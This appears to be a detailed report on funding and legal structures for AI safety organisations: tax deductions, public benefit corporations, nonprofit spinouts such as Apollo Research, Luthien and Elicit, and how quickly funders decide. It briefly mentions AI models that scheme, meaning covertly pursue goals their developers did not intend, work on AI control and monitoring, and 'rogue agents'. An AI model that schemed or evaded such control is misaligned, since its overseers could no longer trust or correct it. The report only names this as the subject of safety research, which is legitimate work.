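Successful founders can become donors or investors. Carol N and Austin point out that AI safety's current funding exists because of people like Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and they expect the next wave to come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, predicts in The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies go public. Total US giving was about $593 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026), so this would be an increase of about 7%, only part of which would go to AI safety.

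These examples show the value of owning part of an enormously successful company, but few safety startups will become one. Moskovitz did not make his fortune in safety, and the money from Anthropic and OpenAI comes from building the technology whose risks the donors hope to reduce. *Consider starting a for-profit company instead* still sees more promise in altruistic people becoming rich than in persuading people with inherited wealth to give, though it acknowledges in a footnote that founders' values may change along the way.

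Austin cited Joey Savoie, who built a successful charity incubator but still has to persuade donors whenever he wants to fund something. Austin thought it would be better if Savoie had become rich. Stewart was fairly confident that Savoie had already directed much more money through his charities than he could have expected to donate after a career in business. Stewart also warned that successful founders are busy, and said regrantors often fail to spend their budgets because choosing grants well takes about a day a week.

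### Tax deductions against faster growth

Carol N and Austin calculate what the tax deduction for gifts to a 501(c)(3) nonprofit is worth at the top federal rate of 37%. Somebody who earns another $100 can give all of it to a nonprofit, but has only $63 left after tax to give to a company:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.37) − 1 = 59%

They set this against growth. Suppose becoming a company adds a 10% chance of growing to ten times the size, and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected size is then:

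(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.9

They describe this 90% gain as worth "way more" than the deduction, but on their figures 1.9 is only about a fifth more than 1.59. The 10% is also an illustration, not an estimate from data.

Congress made the deduction less valuable from 2026. The 37% rate applies to taxable income above $640,600 for a single person and $768,700 for a married couple filing jointly. Donors in that bracket now save only 35 cents per dollar they deduct (Congressional Research Service, *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions*, 2026), so their money goes 54% further than it would as a gift to a company, down from 59%. Donors who itemise also cannot deduct the first part of their giving, up to 0.5% of their income. For a couple with an income of $2 million, that is the first $10,000 each year. If they give $100,000 in cash, they save 35% of $90,000, or $31,500. The gift costs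 them $68,500, so their money goes 46% further.

| Donor in 2026 | How much further the money goes at a nonprofit |
|---|---|
| Couple with a $2 million income, giving $10,000 in cash | 0% |
| The same couple, giving $100,000 in cash | 46% |
| The same couple, giving $1 million in cash | 53% |
| The same couple, giving $100,000 of shares that cost them almost nothing | 124% |
| A corporation taxed at 21%, before its own minimum | 27% |

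These figures cover federal tax only and assume that the couple already itemises. According to the IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*, people who do not itemise can deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts, or $2,000 for a couple, which is too small to matter much for a grant that pays salaries. Corporations can deduct only what they give above 1% of their taxable income.

The tax difference is largest for shares that have risen in value. If the couple sold such shares and gave the cash to a company, they would first owe capital gains tax of up to 23.8%. If they donated them to a public charity instead, they would avoid that tax and could still deduct the shares' market value, within yearly limits. Many of the donors whom AI safety groups hope to attract hold shares in AI companies, so Carol N and Austin's 59% may be too low for them.

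The tax deduction does not matter to other funders. A foundation's donors claimed it when they gave to the foundation, and an investor in a company buys shares hoping to get the money back.

The growth part of the calculation is even more sensitive to its assumptions. The table below compares expected benefit, where 1 is what the organisation would achieve with no deduction and no extra growth. The nonprofit gets the 54% advantage of a cash gift from a top-rate donor, ignoring the minimum.

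| Assumption | Company | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Carol N and Austin's: only the company can grow tenfold | 1.90 | 1.54 |
| The nonprofit has a 10% chance of growing tenfold, the company 20% | 2.80 | 2.92 |
| The company has an extra 40% chance of closing with nothing achieved | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| A company that grows tenfold does half as much good per dollar | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| Benefit rises with the square root of size | 1.22 | 1.24 |

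Any one of these changes puts the nonprofit slightly ahead. The chance that a nonprofit also grows tenfold is especially important to consider after the grant to Resolution. Drift could do more damage than the table shows, because a large company can cause harm, as critics say OpenAI has. If half of the companies that grew tenfold did as much harm as the other half did good, the expected benefit would be 0.9, which is worse than not growing.

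Assuming greater potential growth strengthens the case for a company just as easily. A 1% chance of growing a hundredfold raises expected size to 1.99. The calculation therefore cannot settle the choice for founders in general, but a particular team can use it to see which guess its decision depends on.

### Paying for results afterwards

Austin wants to combine investors' willingness to take early risks with donors' concern for the public. Under his proposal, new organisations would normally be companies, with or without a stated public purpose, and many funders would buy their shares at each stage. Large foundations such as Coefficient Giving would mostly use prizes or retrospective grants to pay for finished work that had done the most good, rather than choosing projects in advance. Such a system, known as an impact market, would let investors profit from research that no customer would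 buy.

He hopes it would end the delays caused by each funder waiting for another to pay. Investors compete to get into a good funding round, so they have a reason to decide quickly.

The prizes would have to be large. If investors paid $500,000 for a 10% stake in each of ten companies, and only one produced results worth rewarding, that company would have to win $50 million for the investors to recover their $5 million. A foundation could make ten ordinary grants of the same size for $5 million. With 50% stakes, investors would break even on a $10 million prize, but the founders would own much less of their companies. In return for the extra money, the foundation would avoid paying for failures and would no longer have to pick winners in advance. Founders would receive much of the prize, which Austin might welcome because they could use it to fund new projects.

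Investors also need to believe that somebody will pay. The founder of the Impact Markets project recalls in *Retroactive funding for alignment* that the team spent about two years trying to start a retroactive funding system. After the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to AI safety, they could not find a final buyer. Coefficient Giving has the money, but would first have to relax its limits on funding companies.

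Governments and companies have made comparable promises in other fields. *How to start an Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* describes how the US government guaranteed $900 million of orders for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, before anyone knew which would work. Frontier, a $925 million fund launched in 2022, commits to buying carbon removal in the same way. Both buyers can count what they receive, in doses or in tonnes. AI safety has no such unit, so a foundation would have to judge how much a piece of research had reduced a danger that may never materialise. It would also have to divide the credit, which was difficult with Timaeus and Resolution. Austin accepts that this would need teams of skilled grantmakers, so his plan would not remove the shortage of them.

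Another problem is that investors may back harmful projects. Stewart notes that venture capitalists can ignore much of the damage a company might do, because bankruptcy limits their losses. An impact market could have the same flaw. If a project is equally likely to do great good or great harm, its investors collect a prize if it does good and lose only their stake if it does harm. A commenter in *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* thought such a market would probably be fine if its main buyer were rich, altruistic and careful, since investors would try to predict that buyer's decisions. The buyer would need to refuse to pay for reckless projects that happened to turn out well, and investors would have to expect that refusal from the start.

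A more modest version needs no shares. In the comments on *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), one reader suggested that a small funder could give a project $50,000 immediately. If Coefficient Giving later granted the project $500,000, $50,000 of that would go back to the small funder, who could use it again. Small funders would then have a reason to back the projects they expect larger funders to support, instead of holding back. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already has a similar arrangement for its "speculation grants". Repayment alone would not cover the small funder's losses on projects that never win a larger grant, so its budget would still shrink unless it got back more than it gave to the successful ones.

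## The case for a company bound to a public mission

Some founders want investors' money but don't want to leave the organisation's purpose to future shareholders. They form a company, usually a public benefit corporation (PBC), and build the purpose into its charter and board before taking much outside money. Carol N and Austin describe the PBC as the usual form for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and many smaller ones. Apollo Research, Luthien and Elicit all adopted this form after starting as nonprofits.

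### What the charter requires

Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must also weigh the interests of people the company materially affects. A decision meets this duty if the directors are well informed and have no conflict of interest, and if a person of sound judgment could approve it. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on its progress towards the public benefit, but it need not publish the report.

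Directors are therefore free to put safety ahead of some profit, but the law does little to require it. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a private company can sue over how directors balance profit and the public benefit. Donors and the public cannot sue, because directors owe them no duty under these provisions. Carol N and Austin conclude that little in the law makes a PBC put its public benefit first, though its legal form helps shield it from investor pressure.

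Founders who want more protection than this have to add it themselves. Variant's *AI Governance*, a venture investor's analysis, recommends protecting the mission from changes with a veto that the board cannot quietly remove, and giving control to a body that does not profit from a sale of the company. Both are easiest to add at the start, before later investors have a say.

### How Apollo Research became a company

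Apollo tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It launched in 2023 with the nonprofit Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) records in *Apollo Research* that it granted $1,535,480 for startup costs in June 2023.

Apollo Research said in its launch announcement that it planned to leave its sponsor within 6 to 12 months and was considering becoming either a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation (PBC). The choice would depend on how much philanthropic money it could find and whether it had a product that both sold and made AI safer. The team was wary of the incentives that came with selling audits, and wrote that ideally it would be funded entirely by donors or governments.

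Apollo Research planned to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) within a year when it asked Manifund's regrantors for money that summer. In its request, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, it said that this would help it grow faster and draw on more kinds of funder. It had raised about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, plus less than $200,000 from others, but thought it could use $5–7 million well in its first year. Some funders had given less because they expected others to give more. Two regrantors decided to grant $300,000 between them. Another supporter, Marcus Abramovitch, wanted Apollo to remain a nonprofit instead of selling audits, and thought funding in the first few years would be pivotal.

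The change took about two and a half years. In the meantime, Open Philanthropy gave another $2,178,700 for general support, bringing its two grants to about $3.7 million. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and it expected to struggle to meet that demand as a nonprofit. It also thought safety research and tools had fallen so far behind AI's capabilities that a much larger response was needed, and that being a PBC would make this easier. It expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to shape it.

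Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property that the company wanted, and the company bought it from the nonprofit at that value. The venture capital firm 50Y led the seed round, and other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund (SAIF). Apollo said investors had offered more than it accepted, but gave no figure for the round. The investment was mainly for building a separate product team, while philanthropy would keep paying for part of the governance work and some of the research.

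Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of both the company and its funders. They have a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had only three seats at the time, so it had one mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting AI's dangers.

With one seat in three or two in six, the mission directors hold a third of the votes, so the other directors can outvote them. If the board stopped growing at five seats, their share would be a fifth. Apollo did not say in its announcement who chooses or can dismiss the mission directors, or whether they can veto anything. An outvoted director still sees what the rest of the board sees and can resign publicly, which may deter some decisions. Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards.

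### Hobbhahn's earlier warning

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, had publicly cautioned other founders about this path. He wrote that a company might start selling a product to pay for safety research, then move its talent to the product because its survival depended on sales. Or it might set out to test the most advanced models but find that only a handful of developers build them, while many other businesses would pay for tests of weaker ones.

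He feared that founders could justify each such step to themselves as good for growth or hiring, and that investors drawn by the product and staff who mainly wanted to ship it would then make the steps hard to reverse. He thought profitable safety work was possible but hard, and advised founders to take money only from people who fully understood and shared the mission.

Apollo follows some of this advice in its plan. It keeps product and research in separate teams and says its investors understand and support the mission. It intends to serve companies at the frontier of AI agents first, then adapt its tools for a broader market. That second stage resembles the drift he described, although the later customers would still be using frontier agents. Hobbhahn's *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), a personal essay that accompanied the announcement, argues that some tools and research can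 be profitable and also make AI meaningfully safer. He limits the claim to AI that can automate safety research and says it is less clear whether it holds for superintelligence.

Four months after the change, Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) described a monitoring product, continuing research on scheming, and a governance team about to open an office in Washington. Four months is too short to tell whether the warning applies to Apollo itself.

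Apollo's PBC status may have deterred few investors. In the comments on *The case for AGI safety products*, someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety startup, said that no investor had seemed to care about its PBC status at the seed stage, and thought the same was true of Theorem Labs. This is weak evidence because it covers only two startups, and their investors may not have cared because they did not expect the status to bind anyone.

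### Luthien and Elicit

Luthien, which builds AI control tools, changed its legal form mainly to move faster. It had a place in Seldon Lab, an accelerator that ran from January to April 2026 and required a for-profit structure. It was still waiting for the IRS to recognise its charitable status, and it found that grant cycles moved more slowly than the market for coding agents, which it wanted to influence.

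Luthien's founders hold shares with seven votes each. If every other share carries one vote, founders who own a fraction f of the company keep a majority as long as:

7f > 1 − f, or f > 1/8

If founders' shares carry seven votes each and all other shares carry one, the founders could sell or give away almost seven-eighths of the company and still win any shareholder vote that needs a simple majority. In Y Combinator's example, the founders end up with about 47% of the shares, which would give them 86% of the votes. This protects the mission from investors, but the founders could still change their minds about it.

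Luthien's charter also authorises a mission director, whom a separate body would elect, an arrangement Luthien likens to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Luthien has deferred the appointment and set no deadline, so that the structure can evolve as the company grows. Until a director takes the seat, the mission depends on the two founders, who have both signed pledges to uphold it.

Elicit had made the same change more than two years earlier. Its AI research assistant began at Ought, a nonprofit that wanted machine learning to help people reason well. Ought sold the intellectual property and transferred most of its staff to Elicit so that the new company could raise money and grow (Ought, 2023). Elicit had over 200,000 monthly users by then and raised $9 million in a seed round led by Fifty Years, which later led Apollo's seed round.

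Ought, a nonprofit, received a stake in Elicit, so it could gain from the company's success. A cash sale would have given it a fixed sum to spend immediately. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, but might resume work if Elicit made money for its investors.

| | Elicit | Apollo Research | Luthien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change announced | September 2023 | January 2026 | Early 2026 |
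| Intellectual property | Bought from Ought after an independent valuation | Bought from the nonprofit at an independent valuation | Founders assigned theirs directly to the company |
| What the nonprofit kept | Shares in Elicit | The payment and its remaining funds | Grants settled case by case |
| Protection beyond PBC status | None announced | Two board seats for mission directors, one of them filled | Seven-vote founder shares, one unfilled board seat |

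Luthien avoided a purchase because its founders assigned their work to the company when they incorporated it. Founders can do this only with work they still own. A company has to buy or license anything that belongs to the nonprofit, unless the nonprofit has already released it for everyone to use.

### Why a nonprofit cannot give its work to a company

Ought's directors could not simply have given Elicit to its staff. *The Sale of Charitable Assets to a For-Profit to Further Exempt Purposes* (Bradrick, 2018) explains that a US nonprofit holds its assets in trust for the purpose for which it raised them. A 501(c)(3) organisation's founding documents must also permanently dedicate its assets to charitable purposes. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* treats taxpayers as the real owners because they subsidised the assets through tax breaks. Anyone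 who wants to use those assets for private profit has to buy them.

The two organisations cannot avoid this by merging in Delaware, where the law forbids a nonprofit corporation without shares from merging with a PBC. Instead, the nonprofit usually sets up a company, transfers the assets to it and sells most or all of the shares. Alternatively, the buyers set up a company, which purchases the assets. For cases where the nonprofit will keep some shares, Santos, Irvin and Rajiyah (2025), in *Key Legal Considerations in Nonprofit Spinout Transactions*, suggest making the company a PBC whose stated benefit closely matches the nonprofit's purpose.

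The nonprofit must then value what it is selling, because it has to receive at least fair market value. The IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* defines this as the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if neither had to make the deal and both knew the relevant facts. For a young safety group, the valuation is largely guesswork, because its main assets may be unfinished code, test methods and a few relationships with AI developers, which nobody trades regularly. California's definition allows any "just and equitable" method when no comparable market exists.

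Santos and colleagues insist on a formal valuation by an independent third party. Bradrick reports that an official at a state charity regulator was less strict, saying unofficially that a costly valuation might not serve a nonprofit whose assets were probably worth little. The official would still expect a detailed explanation of how the parties arrived at the price. This exception could matter to an organisation only a few months old.

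People who will join the company should not set the price on the nonprofit's behalf. Santos and colleagues recommend a committee of directors who have agreed not to join the company or hold a financial interest in it. The founders can give their opinions, but should stay out of the negotiation and the vote. Ought followed this pattern. Its board members, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, had no conflicting interest in Elicit and took advice from nonprofit lawyers. A small nonprofit whose directors all plan to move to the company would first have to recruit other directors. A sponsored project may find it easier to form such a committee, since most of its sponsor's directors will have no stake in the company.

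The penalties for a cheap sale fall on the insiders who gain from it. An insider is anyone who had substantial influence over the nonprofit in the previous five years, or a company in which such a person controls at least 35%. The founder of a sponsored project may also be an insider, because the term can include managers who run a substantial part of a charity's work.

Suppose the software is worth $1 million and the founder's company pays $400,000 for it. The excess benefit is $600,000. The company would owe a 25% tax of $150,000 and would have to return the $600,000 with interest. If it failed to correct the deal in time, it would owe a further 200% tax of $1.2 million. Directors who knowingly approved the sale could also owe up to $20,000 in total.

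The buyer also cannot pay any of the purchase price to the founders, because all of it belongs to the nonprofit. Founders can still earn salaries and shares for their work at the new company. According to Santos and colleagues, charity rules do not limit that pay as long as the nonprofit holds less than half of the company.

Some states require advance notice of the sale. In California, a nonprofit must notify the attorney general 20 days before it sells substantially all of its assets, unless it has a waiver. Many states require no advance approval, but their attorneys general can investigate a sale that looks unfair. Santos and colleagues advise nonprofits to contact the attorney general while still negotiating the main terms.

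A board that cares about safety may prefer a lower bid from a buyer who shares its mission. Bradrick found no clear guidance on whether a board can accept such a bid, and under California's review rules charitable beneficiaries are entitled to maximum value. In one sale, however, a Californian nonprofit invited bids from only three buyers, chosen partly for their ability to expand its work. The buyer paid cash, the price was within the range of an independent valuation, and the attorney general did not object.

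The IRS was much less forgiving in a 2013 ruling on a nonprofit that trained car mechanics. The nonprofit sold everything to a related company for shares, at a price its board had set without an appraisal. Most of the company's shareholders were the nonprofit's officers and directors. The company promised to buy back the nonprofit's shares in monthly instalments, but stopped payments for two years when it ran short of cash. Over five years, the nonprofit did almost nothing except hold cash and shares. The IRS decided that it had become a way to subsidise the company and did not qualify for tax exemption.

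Ought also took shares and expected to be nearly dormant, but it had an independent board and an independent valuation. Any nonprofit that sells for shares still needs a plan to use the proceeds for charitable purposes, because the IRS dislikes nonprofits that just hold them.

### What happens to unspent grants

Grant money stays with the nonprofit as well. If a grant was for a particular project, the nonprofit cannot pass unspent money to the company for something else. NCFP's *Good Grants Gone Bad*, advice for family foundations, says a funder can take the money back, allow more time, or agree in writing to another charitable use. If the nonprofit closes, whatever remains must still go to charitable purposes.

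To continue supporting the work, a private foundation can make a new grant to the company, with closer supervision. Under the IRS's *Terms of grants*, the company must promise to repay anything it does not spend on the grant's purpose, report every year and make its accounts available. It also cannot use the money for lobbying or elections. Under these conditions, a PBC can combine charitable grants with investment if it can show which money paid for what.

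Luthien contacted every donor to its nonprofit and dealt with each grant separately. Apollo had warned foundations since 2023 that it might become a PBC, so the change should not have surprised them. When Apollo announced the change, it had not decided what to do with its nonprofit, but it intended to spend the nonprofit's remaining funds on the same mission, for example by supporting other work on evaluations.

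### Turning a company into a nonprofit

Converting a company into a nonprofit because it regrets taking investment is harder than the reverse, since all its shareholders must give up their shares. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Converting a For-Profit into a Nonprofit* warns that the company may have to buy out minority shareholders. Buying out investors who own 20% of a company worth $10 million would cost $2 million, which a company that plans to rely on donations is unlikely to have to spare.

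Investors may also be able to block a conversion to a nonprofit. The Maine Legislature's *Action on plan of nonprofit conversion* requires approval from a majority of each class of shares that votes separately. Early investors often hold a separate class, so they could refuse even if the founders owned most of the company. Most startups are Delaware companies and follow different rules, but their investors often negotiate vetoes. Investors who hold only SAFEs cannot vote, but would probably want their money back.

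Converting to a tax-exempt organisation can also bring a large tax bill. Rutgers' *Reg. 1.337(d)-4 Taxable to Tax-Exempt* reproduces a federal rule that generally taxes a company that becomes tax-exempt as if it had sold all its assets at market value. A company whose software was worth $5 million and had a tax basis of zero would owe $1.05 million at the 21% corporate rate, with no sale proceeds to pay it. Bloomberg Tax's *Corporations Converting to 501(c)(3) Face Potential Income Tax Trap* notes that purely charitable motives do not prevent the tax, though several struggling newspapers have still converted.

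A new company can avoid the tax on converting to a nonprofit if it becomes tax-exempt within three tax years after the year it was formed. A company formed in March 2026 that uses calendar years therefore has until the end of 2029. This exception covers a company that changes its own status, but not one that transfers its assets to a separate nonprofit. After the change, the assets belong to charity permanently, and the former owners can get them back only by paying at least fair market value.

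### Whether starting as a nonprofit keeps more options open

These rules seem to support Woods's advice to try a nonprofit first. A nonprofit can sell its work to a company at a fair price, but investors can prevent a company from becoming a nonprofit. Starting as a nonprofit therefore lets founders decide later, with better information, an advantage economists call option value. Apollo, for example, worked on donors' money for two and a half years, found out during that time that AI developers wanted its evaluations, and then raised money from investors.

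However, waiting to form a company costs more if the nonprofit's work becomes valuable. If its intellectual property is worth $1 million, buying it would take a fifth of a $5 million seed round. Founders who had started with a company would already own that work through their shares. The nonprofit can spend the payment on more safety work, so a donor would not see it as wasted, but the founders have less money to build the company.

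The process also takes time that a small team could spend on research. *What we learned spinning out a project from Hive to Sentient* describes a project that took about nine months to leave its host nonprofit, although its organisers think many projects could do it in three to five months. A sale to investors also requires a valuation and a negotiation. Luthien's accelerator programme lasted four months, so a founder who began the process after receiving such an offer could easily miss the programme.

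Until the company sells shares, founders who own all of it can also vote to convert it to a nonprofit, and they can avoid the tax charge if they act within the first few years. Meanwhile, as a PBC with a charitable purpose, it can ask Coefficient Giving for a grant or join an accelerator that accepts only companies, though it cannot offer donors a tax deduction.

Selling shares is therefore much harder to undo than registering a company. A team with willing donors and no clear customer has good reason to start as a nonprofit or under a sponsor, as long as it decides early who will own the code. A team that already expects to sell a product may do better with a PBC that the founders own outright, because it will not have to buy back its own work.

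### Where the three views part

The three views differ on speed. Luthien found grants too slow, but Coefficient Giving took only six weeks to confirm Resolution's grant. They also differ on how much important work someone will pay for. Apollo raised investment to build its product while donors kept supporting its governance work. A group that did only governance might find no investors.

The deepest disagreement is over mission drift. In *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, Woods expects pressure from customers to draw companies away from safety, while Mawby and Landes think some of that pressure corrects bad ideas. Apollo is betting that independent directors and carefully chosen investors can keep a company committed to its mission.

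## How philanthropic funders decide and how long they take

Philanthropic funders differ a great deal in who decides and how often, so grants were too slow for Luthien but quick for Resolution. Founders most need to know the decision time, which runs from a complete application or first pitch to a yes or no. Payment comes after that, sometimes months later.

None of the main AI safety funders seems to publish a median decision time. They publish targets and occasionally a favourable example. The AI Safety Research Fund, a small newcomer that was raising money in 2025, wrote that some existing funders had promised four weeks but averaged more than five months. This is weak evidence, because the fund didn't name those funders or give any data, and it was competing with them for donors.

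### Coefficient Giving speeds up

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the hurry. Many experts now think AI could transform society within a few years, sooner than they used to expect. The funder also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. Because hiring and planning take time regardless of money, it considers a grant today worth more than the same grant in two years.

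Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and cut several steps to decide faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving's main example of this faster grantmaking is an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

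Those 12 days are a chosen example, so they are little evidence of the typical wait. A Fields medallist needs less vetting than an unknown founder, and Resolution also had a well-known leader. Both waits were counted from the first conversation, which leaves out the time it takes to get one.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, gives a better idea of what an ordinary applicant can expect. Applicants spent about an hour on a short expression of interest. Coefficient Giving aimed to answer within three weeks, and said most people would hear within one. Successful applicants then wrote a full proposal, which took two to six hours, and waited up to three more weeks to learn whether a grantmaker would investigate it. An applicant could therefore wait six weeks before the investigation began, and Coefficient Giving gave no target for how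 long the investigation would take. These targets date from before it streamlined its process in spring 2026, so the wait may now be shorter.

First grants under Coefficient Giving's governance call were usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. People with smaller projects were supposed to try other funders first, and new organisations with several aims were mostly out of scope. Coefficient Giving closed the call so that its staff could spend more time finding and filling important gaps. That may well be a better use of their time, but the change favours founders whom grantmakers already know or can easily find.

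### Project Tailwind

Other founders can seek funding through Project Tailwind. Besides pre-seed and seed grants, Coefficient Giving offers "scale" funding of $20 million to $200 million or more for exceptional founding teams and organisations with a strong record. Founders may budget for competitive salaries, including their own.

Promising candidates write a proposal and then pitch to the Tailwind team in a short meeting, though the strongest may go straight to the pitch. Coefficient Giving aims for a "rapid decision" and payment soon afterwards, but doesn't specify a number of days. It doesn't expect to answer every submission. It automatically discards those that are unrelated to catastrophic risk or that its systems flag as AI-generated, and it may close the call if it receives too many. Some founders will therefore never get a decision, and an average decision time that excludes them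 would make the process look faster than it is.

Companies that do not get a grant may still benefit from applying, because Coefficient Giving can refer promising ones to investors who care about safety if the founders agree. Recipients outside the US may wait longer for their money.

In addition to taking applications, the programme uses a team of talent scouts, a bounty for people who refer successful founders, and pitch days with partner organisations, according to Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*.

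The $1 billion total is a poor guide to what a first-time founder can expect. About $300 million of it went to people with a long record in the field, through three grants: Resolution's grant; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies AI control; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on which grants to make, and planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. It uses the S-process, in which several evaluators, known as recommenders, each say how they would spend the money and software combines their answers.

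A recommender draws a curve for each project, rather than just giving it a score, to show how valuable the next dollar would be given how much the project has already received. The curve usually falls, because a team's first $100,000 tends to matter more than its fifth. Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to give and rates the first dollar for project A at 10 points, falling steadily to zero at $400,000. Project B starts at 6 points and falls to zero at $600,000.

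The software funds only A until its next dollar is worth 6 points, which happens at $160,000. It then divides the remaining $140,000 so that the next dollar is always worth the same at both projects. A ends up with $200,000 and B with $100,000:

10 − 10 × (200 ÷ 400) = 6 − 6 × (100 ÷ 600) = 5 points

Tallinn rates the recommenders in a similar way, so those whose judgement he trusts most allocate more of the money. The recommenders meet to discuss the applications and can change their curves until the end of the final meeting.

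A project can win a grant because one recommender values it highly, even if the others would give it nothing. This helps founders with unusual ideas, but it also makes it easier for one recommender to fund something the others think is harmful.

Twelve recommenders took part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The round distributed about $34 million, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at 86%, or roughly $29 million.

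A successful applicant to SFF's main 2026 round might wait more than eight months for the money. Applications closed on 22 April, and SFF expected to announce results in September, 19 to 23 weeks later, and to pay by the end of the year. It scheduled November results for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, which few AI safety groups would enter.

### Speculation grants

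SFF has a faster route for organisations that cannot wait. It gives budgets to trusted individuals, called speculators, who can approve a grant at any time of year. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. In the next round, SFF replenishes speculators' budgets according to how their choices fare, so they have a reason to back projects the recommenders will also like.

Applicants use the same form for both kinds of grant, and a speculation grant guarantees that the recommenders will consider the project in the main round. SFF reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant, so very few projects reach the main round without one. The figure does not show what share of all applicants succeed.

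SFF is more open to companies than Coefficient Giving is. It can recommend either a grant or an investment, and does not require a company to be a PBC. The company must already be incorporated and have a bank account, and SFF may impose stricter conditions on companies outside the US, UK, Canada and Australia.

However, SFF normally requires grant recipients to release their intellectual property for anyone to use, including software under open-source licences. A research group may have planned to do that anyway, but a company could be giving away the product it hoped to sell. SFF allows exceptions where publication would defeat the purpose, such as for the design of parts that reveal tampering.

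### Lightcone Commons and quarterly rounds

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, helped build the software behind the S-process. In 2026 it launched Lightcone Commons, which opens a similar process to any number of funders. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, were among those due to take part in the first round. Lightcone expected that round to distribute $15–25 million.

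Lightcone plans four rounds a year and aims to announce results two months after each deadline. Applications for the first round closed on 22 August, so results were due around 22 October. By 14 November, Lightcone Commons had reported on its website that it had decided the grants. The results may have come on time, and someone who applied on the last day waited at most 12 weeks.

It is less clear whether SFF met its September target. SFF contacts applicants directly about their results, and it had warned that its dates might change.

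How often a funder runs rounds affects the total wait more than how quickly it decides. Suppose SFF runs one main round a year and takes five months to decide. An application ready at a random time would wait an average of six months for the deadline and five for the decision, or 11 months in total. With four rounds a year and a two-month decision, the average would be three and a half months. Founders can shorten the wait by planning around a deadline, but they cannot always choose when they need money.

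Lightcone also has an equivalent of speculation grants, in which a funder gives someone a budget to make grants immediately. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the project wins $60,000 in the next round, $10,000 of the award refills the budget and the project receives the other $50,000. Lightcone hopes that most successful applicants will eventually get some money this way within one or two weeks, but it limited these grants in the first round.

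The application is short, and Lightcone also imports applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and grantmaking.ai, a public database of projects that need money. Individuals, nonprofits and companies can all apply. Some participating funders can give only for charitable purposes, so a company has fewer potential backers.

### Small grants from small teams

Coefficient Giving leaves most grants below $200,000 to other funders. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which began in 2017, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. It was in a transitional period in 2026, so its funding could be delayed. It has not reported its payouts for a long time, but a rough outside estimate for this year is about $3 million.

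Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, an average of about $154,000 each. With another $2 million, Manifund would give 10 to 15 regrantors initial budgets of $100,000 each, then add to the budgets of those who chose grants well. It would prefer to raise $5 million, enough to give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 more, with some left for top-ups.

A regrantor can commit money within days because nobody else has to evaluate the project first. Manifund also argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few excellent opportunities, often among friends or colleagues, that a large foundation would never see.

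For example, when Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, was looking for work in 2023, the regrantor Joel Becker paid him $7,200 to spend five weeks doing research instead of applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million. Another regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, gave $190,000 to a project by a PhD student and an undergraduate. The project became a standard test of whether an AI model still has dangerous knowledge after its developers try to remove it.

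Manifund presents these as its greatest successes, so they do not show how well the average regrant turns out. Another drawback of relying on personal contacts is that it favours founders who already know a regrantor.

Two other funders have a reputation for speed. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in 2023 to fill urgent gaps with money from several donors. It has raised $30 million over three years. BlueDot Impact began making rapid grants to individuals and new projects in 2026. It had given about $400,000 when it announced plans to increase that tenfold.

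LTFF, Manifund, AISTOF and BlueDot each have only about one full-time person working on AI safety grants. This helps explain their speed, since there is no committee to convene. But applications may pile up if that person leaves or falls ill.

### Donor advisers and public programmes

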